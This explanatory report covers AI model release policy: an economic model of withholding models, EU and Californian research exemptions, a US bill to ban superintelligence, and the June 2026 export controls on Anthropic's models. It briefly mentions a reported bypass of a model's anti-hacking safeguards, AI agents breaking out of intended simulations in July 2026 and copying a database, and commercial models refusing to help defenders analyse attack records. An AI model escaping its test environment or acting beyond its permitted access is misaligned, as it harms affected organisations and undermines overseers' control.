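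The defenders may be companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They counted only effects on security, so other benefits of publishing might still outweigh the harm.

The most debatable part of their framework is the advice that researchers ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is sensible if others are likely to cooperate, because without it each group can use the next as its excuse. Several groups held back in 2019, but the Brown students released their copy, and after that OpenAI's restraint protected hardly anyone. A laboratory with determined rivals has to consider what those rivals will do.

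The answer under this framework is also different for the 2026 models that find software flaws. Programmers can patch most of the flaws these models find, so the practices of computer security suit them better than they suited GPT-2. The same reasoning does not extend to releasing such a model's weights, because attackers then get a continuing supply of new flaws and defenders have to keep up with all of them.

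### A worked example

The framework identifies which factors matter but not how much each one matters. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the length of each delay is so important.

A laboratory is deciding whether to withhold a model that attackers would use to do 20 units of expected harm a month. If it withholds the model, attackers will need 3 months to get an equivalent, so withholding prevents 3 × 20 = 60 units of harm. Legitimate users have fewer alternatives and will wait 12 months, losing 4 units of benefit a month, or 48 in total. Withholding the model therefore has a net benefit of 12 units.

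Now suppose attackers need only 2 months. Withholding prevents 40 units of harm but still causes a loss of 48, for a net loss of 8. The break-even point is 2.4 months. In this example, a laboratory that misjudged the attackers' delay by a few weeks could make the wrong decision, even if it knew exactly how dangerous the model was.

### Commey's model of delay

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) develops this idea into an economic model with three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easily available. Defenders are the many people and organisations that maintain and protect computer systems.

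In the model, the time each group takes to get a substitute is random. Each group has a constant chance of getting one at any moment, set by a yearly rate, and its average wait is 1 divided by that rate. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The model also discounts the future, so access next year counts for less than access now.

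If a group finds substitutes at rate λ and the discount rate is ρ, its expected access under restriction, measured in discounted years, is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). With Commey's ρ of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90. Both would get 2.86 under immediate release, so defenders lose more from restriction. The paper's central result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey calls the mathematics elementary, and the result is close to common sense, but people who defend withholding as a way to buy time often don't say which group they expect to gain that time.

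Release adds most to the group least likely to have a substitute otherwise. If the model is worth q to a group, immediate release raises the group's expected capability after t years by q × e^(−λt), where e^(−λt) is the chance that it would still have no substitute. With Commey's rates and equal usefulness, release adds 0.39 of the model's value to sophisticated attackers after one year and 0.50 to defenders. Opportunists may have no other source, and would then gain almost the full value. If the attackers' rate were instead 0.2 and the defenders' 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders after one year.

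Commey then adds up the benefits over time and subtracts the harms. Sophisticated attackers increase the harm and defenders reduce it, especially when many different defenders have access. Opportunistic misuse adds more harm, and publishing weights brings a further one-off deduction because nobody can recall them.

In a simplified version, there is often a speed of substitution above which release is better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that release would leave society 60 units worse off if sophisticated attackers had no other way to get the model, and that they would do 100 units of harm in total if they had it from the start. Release is better if they would do at least 60 of those 100 units of harm even under restriction. With a discount rate of 0.35, this means their average wait for a substitute is shorter than about 1.9 years. But if opportunists would do enough damage, restriction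 is better however fast substitution is.

### Four ways to release a model

The full calculation compares four policies. The scores below use Commey's illustrative inputs, and a score closer to zero is better. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and the last column gives the share of combinations in which each policy scored best.

| Policy | How it works | Score | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|
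| Defenders first | Chosen defenders get the model early, then everyone gets the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone gets the weights at once, with protections that skilled users can remove | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | People use the model through the developer or with its permission | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Everyone gets the weights at once, with little protection | −1.955 | 6.8% |

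Safeguards are useful even though sophisticated attackers can remove them, because they still discourage opportunists. However, they hinder some legitimate work.

The defenders-first policy resembles giving software makers time to patch a flaw. Anthropic tried something similar in 2026 when it gave more than 40 technology companies access to its Mythos model, a decision that RubicOnline compared to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. A head start helps only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that the defenders succeed is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). With Commey's illustrative inputs and a head start of 1.72 years, that chance is about 72 per cent. If defenders took two years on average and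 attackers three months, a one-year head start would succeed only 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one would not do much better.

The worked example above leaves out most of this. It has two policies, fixed delays, no discounting and no permanent losses. It also treats legitimate users only as people who miss out on benefits, whereas Commey's defenders reduce the harm that attackers do. Opportunists are probably the most important omission. If the example included opportunists who would together do 1 unit of harm a month and had no substitute for two years, withholding would prevent another 24 units of harm. In the version where sophisticated attackers need only 2 months, withholding would then prevent 64 units of harm and forgo 48 units of benefit, so it would again be the better policy.

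Commey's results confirm how much opportunists matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes made less difference, with controlled access best in 25.3 per cent of cases where they were slowest and 12.9 per cent where they were fastest.

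### Weak points

The inputs are illustrative rather than measured, so the percentages do not show how likely a policy is to be right. The percentages also depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones, nearly the same as the 33.4 per cent for safeguarded open weights.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently is also doubtful. When another company publishes a comparable model, both groups can download it on the same day. If most people get a substitute this way, the two groups' waits will be more alike than independence would imply, and restriction will favour attackers less.

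Commey's model treats access as all or nothing, and in its basic form people can use published weights immediately. But Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small organisations have. When Commey added a delay between downloading weights and using them well, immediate release with safeguards did better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders could put the weights to use faster than sophisticated attackers.

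The largest gap in Commey's model is its treatment of catastrophes. It takes irreversible harm as an input, set at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights. Raising that value to about 0.73, less than double, is enough to rank controlled access above immediate release of those weights. Someone who thinks an AI system could help start a pandemic would choose a far higher number, and the calculation could not be used to prove them wrong. Commey's model is more useful for capabilities such as finding software flaws, where most of the harm is limited and defenders can use the same tool.

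A laboratory that makes this decision for itself also has commercial interests. Controlled access protects its subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, and open release can win customers for its other products while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Commey therefore wants a laboratory that says it is withholding a model to gain time to name the groups it expects to delay, estimate how long each would take to find a substitute, and say what protection defenders will put in place meanwhile. OpenAI's studies of GPT-2 covered how convincing the model's text was and how easily software could detect it, but they did not estimate how long propagandists would have to wait for something similar.

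Nobody has yet measured the most important inputs, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is one example of a restriction delaying defenders. The company's security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own for work that commercial models refuse, but did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

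## Research exemptions in European and American AI laws

OpenAI decided how long to hold back GPT-2 and could revise that decision every month, but legislators have to decide in advance which research to exempt, for developers and models they know nothing about. The European Union exempts research by its purpose and gives open models lighter duties. California exempts models below a certain size and puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues. A bill before the US Congress would exempt much less research than either.

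### Research under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly regulates products. It imposes duties on those who put AI on the European market or into use there, and two clauses in Article 2 exempt most laboratory research.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A historian's program for reading damaged manuscripts would qualify. If a museum later sold the program to the public, research would no longer be its sole purpose and the exemption would end.

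Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before anyone puts the AI system or model on the market or into service. The exemption applies to companies as well as universities. Other European law, such as data protection, still applies.

The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Suppose a team builds software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The team can try it on old applications in the laboratory without following the Act. Before trying it on current applicants, the team needs a testing plan, an official's approval and, normally, the applicants' informed consent. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

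This works well for hiring software but less well for the break-ins of July 2026. The Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, and OpenAI and Anthropic had intended their tests to be simulations. A company could argue that the exemption covers the test it meant to run, though the organisation whose database a model had copied would probably dispute that. The drafters seem to have assumed that testing would move outside the laboratory only when people chose to move it.

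The Act also has a gap for models that a company uses but never sells. According to its preamble, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes, as long as these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore use a very capable model for its own AI research for months without having any duties under these rules.

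The exemption for development is narrower for the largest models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's size threshold, which may happen before training ends. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model's life starts with its main training run, and the developer should assess serious risks from then on. The two rules are consistent if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, but they are hard to apply if it has not decided whether to do so.

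### Open models and the 10^25 threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks. Article 53(1) gives their developers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

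Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for models released under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow people to use, change and distribute the model. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, but does not have to publish the training data or code.

The reasoning is sensible because a developer that has published a model's weights and design has already given other companies much of what the documents would contain. The copyright and training-data duties remain because weights reveal little about the texts a developer used.

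Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that permits only research does not count as open source. A university that shares weights with other scientists but forbids commercial use could therefore have to complete more paperwork than one that lets anyone use them for any purpose, unless it can rely on the general exemption for research.

Open models lose this relief if the Commission classes them as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach.

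Every developer of a model in this class, open or closed, must test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense for weights that anybody can download. A voluntary code of practice for these developers partly resolves the problem by exempting models from its security commitments if they are less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is a crude test of marginal risk, because a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

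### Three models under the Act

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Three invented models show how the rules apply.

A university trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 6 × 10^20 operations, to study how language models learn grammar. The university never releases the model, so Article 2(6) excludes it. A much larger model would also be exempt if research remained its only purpose.

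A start-up trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights under an open-source licence. Training takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about 7 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold. The model is still large enough to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, which use 10^23 operations as a rough minimum. The start-up needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but it does not have to produce the two sets of documents.

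A larger company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text and publishes it under the same licence. The training takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold, so the company must carry out the safety duties in addition to all four ordinary duties. It may still publish the weights, because the Act does not forbid the release of large open models, but its risk assessment must take into account that users can remove the safeguards.

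The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. An order to withdraw an open model could stop the developer from distributing it but would not remove the copies on other people's computers.

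### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act a week before these powers began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the changes delay some duties, ease others for certain businesses and add new prohibited practices. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to The National Law Review. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

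The law firm Cooley also mentions clarifications of the Act's scope. The Commission's original proposal did not change the research exemptions, the relief for open models or the 10^25 threshold, and Fazlioglu, of the privacy association IAPP, says the Act's structure and risk-based approach remain intact. The duties on general-purpose models had applied to new models since August 2025, so the delay matters more to the team with the hiring software than to any of the three model developers.

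### SB 1047 and its academic critics

California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and cost more than $100 million. No university could afford to train such a model.

Before training began, developers would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety plan. They could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The same rule would have limited a company's own use of the model, except for training and reasonable evaluation. A laboratory could therefore have studied a model that it was not allowed to release.

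The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the best-known academic case against the bill in *Fortune* that August. She objected that developers cannot predict every misuse of a model and should not be liable for what others do with it. She feared that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, because somebody might switch off the program they depended on. Universities rely on open models because they cannot train their own, so she expected academic research to suffer. She also called the thresholds arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

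Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, answered her in the same magazine. He pointed out that the bill applied only to extremely expensive models and that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. In a separate letter, he, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

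Bengio was right about the shutdown rule, which legislators had already amended to exclude such copies. Li's argument about liability was stronger. Under the final text, the original developer had to take reasonable care over modified versions of its model, unless somebody else had spent more than $10 million and used a great deal of computing power to make the changes. A company considering an open release would have had to consider modifications it couldn't see or prevent, and the safest choice might have been to keep the weights private. Professors could still have legally studied downloaded models, but they might have had fewer good ones to download, though nobody estimated how many fewer.

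Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main reason, almost the opposite of Li's, was that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

### What SB 53 changed

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on frontier AI policy. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for employees who report dangers. Wiener used much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The law took effect in January 2026.

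| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications by the developer |
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains such a model | Basic duties for anyone who trains one; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
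| Before release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | No compulsory audits |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Employees who speak out | Protection for employees in general and for contractors | Protection for employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents |
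| Public computing | Plans for a public computing cluster | The same, if the state provides the money |

The main change is that SB 53 does not let the state block a model's release because it is dangerous. A large company must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that honestly describes a serious danger, follows its plan and releases the model anyway may not have broken this law.

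SB 53 met most of Li's objections about liability and open models. It does not require a shutdown mechanism or hold developers responsible for every modified copy of their models. A company that publishes weights has roughly the same duties as one that sells access. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment under the law, so a company can give outside researchers early access without first publishing a release report.

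SB 53 did not resolve the objection, which Newsom had also made, that the size threshold was arbitrary. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but required a state department to recommend updates every year. It also did not address bias or deepfakes, but that is a minor fault in a law about catastrophes, and other laws can cover them.

SB 53 narrowed the protection for employees to people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities without retaliation, and large companies must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. An engineer who works on something else and notices a danger by chance may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. This is a weakness because SB 53 depends heavily on companies' own accounts of what they do.

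The most useful part of SB 53 for academics may be CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. The law created a group to plan the cluster, which would preferably be within the University of California. Research exemptions can leave academics free to train large models, but they also need chips, which a working cluster would provide. The law did not provide the money to build it.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, something the EU's rules on models largely leave out. This gives officials some warning about models the public has never seen, without restricting the research. Independent checks may follow. In September 2026 Newsom ordered the state to speed up a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say,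 'slow it down''* (2026).

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and ban systems with certain warning signs.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that the best models of 2026 already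 fit that earlier description.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The bill's threshold is almost the same as the EU's, but it would stop work on systems that the EU allows with extra duties.

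The bill's ban on systems with warning signs, which it calls "precursor characteristics", could affect far more research. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits. These include the abilities to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

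Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use, and its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who stated in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is more debatable. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

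The word "possess" matters most to academics. A university that had downloaded an open-weight model able to break into computers could violate the ban without training anything. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception, and those models would also have a forbidden trait. The sponsors' summary lists no exemption for research, but it has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that someone would have to be allowed to work on such systems.

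Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. Smaller systems without the listed traits would remain legal, so a hospital could keep developing a program that reads X-rays. The bans apply to systems, not papers. But some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A cautious university lawyer would probably tell researchers to avoid work close to what the bill bans, much as Stanford's lawyer told Hellman's students not to speak.

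The think tank ITIF (2026) called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science. Supporters do not deny those benefits but think the possible loss is too great to risk. One supporter, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill would put the burden of proof on developers.

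The bill is very unlikely to pass. Fortune reported that it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In November Casar proposed that the next Congress pass a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, the longer bill uses that term once without defining it. A shorter bill would need a definition that distinguishes a model that improves itself from one that helps an engineer write code, and much AI research now falls between the two.

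### Exempting by purpose, size, openness or wealth

The three invented models fare very differently under the two laws and the bill.

| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| University model, never released (6 × 10^20 operations) | Exempt as research | Too small | Legal unless it has a listed trait |
| Smaller open model (7.2 × 10^23) | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Too small | Legal unless it has a listed trait |
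| Larger open model (3.6 × 10^25) | All ordinary duties and the safety duties | Too small | Work paused; banned if it has a listed trait |

An exemption based on purpose comes closest to what defenders of research freedom want, because it protects research of any size. But a research purpose does not make an experiment safe, and an AI agent that escapes from a research test can do the same damage as one that escapes from a product. Purposes also change, and a company can describe nearly everything it does before a launch as research.

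Size is easier to check. A developer can estimate its training operations before it starts, and a small laboratory can tell that it is exempt without hiring a lawyer. But size is a poor guide to particular dangers. The largest version of the genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb above, training it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a fiftieth of California's. None of these laws required its makers to leave viruses that infect humans out of its training data. A developer can also get much of a large model's ability with far less computing by training a small model on the large one's answers.

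Lighter rules for open models help the universities and small firms that depend on those models, but they also encourage the only form of release that nobody can reverse. The EU limits this problem by not applying the lighter rules to models with systemic risk. Difficult cases then depend on the size threshold and on the Commission's power to designate smaller models.

A revenue test spares developers that cannot afford much paperwork, and it does more than a size test to address LeCun's complaint that regulation favours large companies. However, revenue does not measure how dangerous a company's models are. An AI start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors before it earns $500 million in a year. Under SB 53, such a company would still have to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but it would not need a plan for catastrophic risks.

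Legislators could also exempt particular institutions. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. Such an exemption would be simple for professors to use, but it would not help independent researchers or nonprofit laboratories, and a university that partners with a company would have to work out which of them developed the model.

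The Sanders and Casar bill avoids most of these gaps by basing its rules on what a system can do. That is the right basis if the concern is dangerous capabilities, but it requires a test that people can apply before they break the law. The bill's general definition of a warning sign, "could lead to" superintelligence, does not provide one. A narrower version might name a few abilities, set a level of performance for each, and license approved laboratories to study systems above that level. Mandatory testing before release would need similar definitions. Researchers might still not know whether a model needs a licence until they have trained it.

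## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used existing export controls to restrict two of the world's most capable AI models. Daniel Bernstein had fought the same kind of rules over his encryption program. The government applied them to these models even though foreigners could only use the models over the internet, not download them.

### Eighteen days in June

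Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

On Friday afternoon Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before letting any "foreign person" anywhere in the world use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and breaking it could bring civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick cited laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationalities at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody,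 including Americans.

Officials explained the controls to journalists. The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks said the bypass could make a "cyber weapon" work. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had given it 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down without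 providing any details. Most of these people were anonymous, and all of them had an interest in how the events were reported.

A rule about nationality would be an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could exploit the fault as easily as a foreign one. The rule makes more sense as a response to another reported worry, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. But that report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

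On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted even though it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could sign up for it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

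### Anthropic's evidence and concessions

Anthropic argued from the start that the bypass added almost no risk. In the case Amazon reported, Fable 5 had found some software flaws and written code to demonstrate one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

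This is the right comparison, and the government never published its own. But Anthropic was judging its own product while it was off the market. Its tests also covered only what Amazon had obtained, so they could not rule out that a more persistent attacker would get further, although Anthropic said that nobody had found a method that unlocked the model's hacking abilities in general.

The company nevertheless changed the model by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, prompt warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The controls lasted 18 days, but the arrangement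 that ended them has no end date. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's final letter made the withdrawal depend on cooperation of this kind, including over future models, and warned that he could reimpose the controls.

Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, also began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. It would score four things: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools (its marginal risk), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could learn the technique. If officials had used such a scale in June, they would at least have had to say which of the four worried them.

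In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block a dangerous model, provided it does so through a fair, transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company objected that Lutnick's letter did not come from such a process.

### A licence requirement for one company

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without announcing the requirement or inviting comments first. The department had often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never used one this broadly.

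Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The controls covered all foreigners, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a hospital in Toronto as well as a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some reason to worry about military intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner.

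The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which applies when someone releases controlled technology or source code to them. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to *Deemed exports*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls.

The rule applies fairly well to some of Anthropic's engineers, because they work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein pointed out that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. They had to wait two weeks for their exemption. The order affected research most directly by determining who could study the model inside the laboratory that made it.

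It is much less clear that the rule covers an ordinary user, who types a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that nothing has been "released" to such a person. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access alone to technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

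Mayer Brown adds that in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau took the view that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that a foreign company with access to a model could gradually acquire its capabilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to develop software for cyberattacks. This second argument comes closer to the actual danger, but it would justify controlling only those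 answers, while Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners whatever they used the models for.

Four members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. According to Representative Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure the law requires for emerging technology, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether using a model counts as exporting it. Bernstein's case ended in much the same way after the government relaxed its encryption rules.

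### How the exclusions apply to a hosted model

The exclusions for published information and fundamental research, which took shape during the disputes over cryptography and Soviet spying, still limit what the department can control. They apply well to papers but awkwardly to a model that a company offers as a service.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the first exclusion, software is no longer subject to these controls once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on the internet is enough, and so is selling it through a subscription open to anyone. The Harvard Law Review essay presents this as a plausible exemption for Anthropic, which had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. But those people could get only the model's answers, not a copy of the model to pass on, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public.

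The exclusion is more useful for exposing a weakness in the government's position. If letting someone use a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, and the model starts to look published. If use is not release, there was no export to license. The department's best answer would be that subscribers could not redistribute the model, but it would then be conceding that they never really received it.

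The second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results can become subject to export control once a company decides to keep them proprietary. Export controls could therefore apply to the weights produced by a new training method but not to a paper on the method.

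This exclusion also does not cover controlled technology that a scientist is given to do the research. A foreign doctoral student at an American university may publish her findings, but that would not entitle her to use a controlled model to reach them. This limit mattered little when the controlled equipment was a specialised machine that few researchers used, but it matters more if researchers in every field come to depend on a few models.

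Export law gives the government more power over a model that its developer can switch off than over one whose weights have been published and can't be recalled. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights for anyone to download and share, the exclusion for published software would probably have applied.

### The 2025 rule on weights

An earlier rule had made the same distinction deliberately. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In licensing decisions, officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the rule did not cover published weights because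 nobody can contain them once they are on the internet. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

| | Rule of January 2025 | Letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Sending weights abroad | Letting any foreign person use the model |
| Models covered | The most advanced closed-weight models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
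| Warning | Published, with four months to prepare and comment | Private, and effective at once |
| Reasons | A published account of the general risks | None in the letter |
| Outcome | Dropped before companies had to comply | Withdrawn after 18 days |

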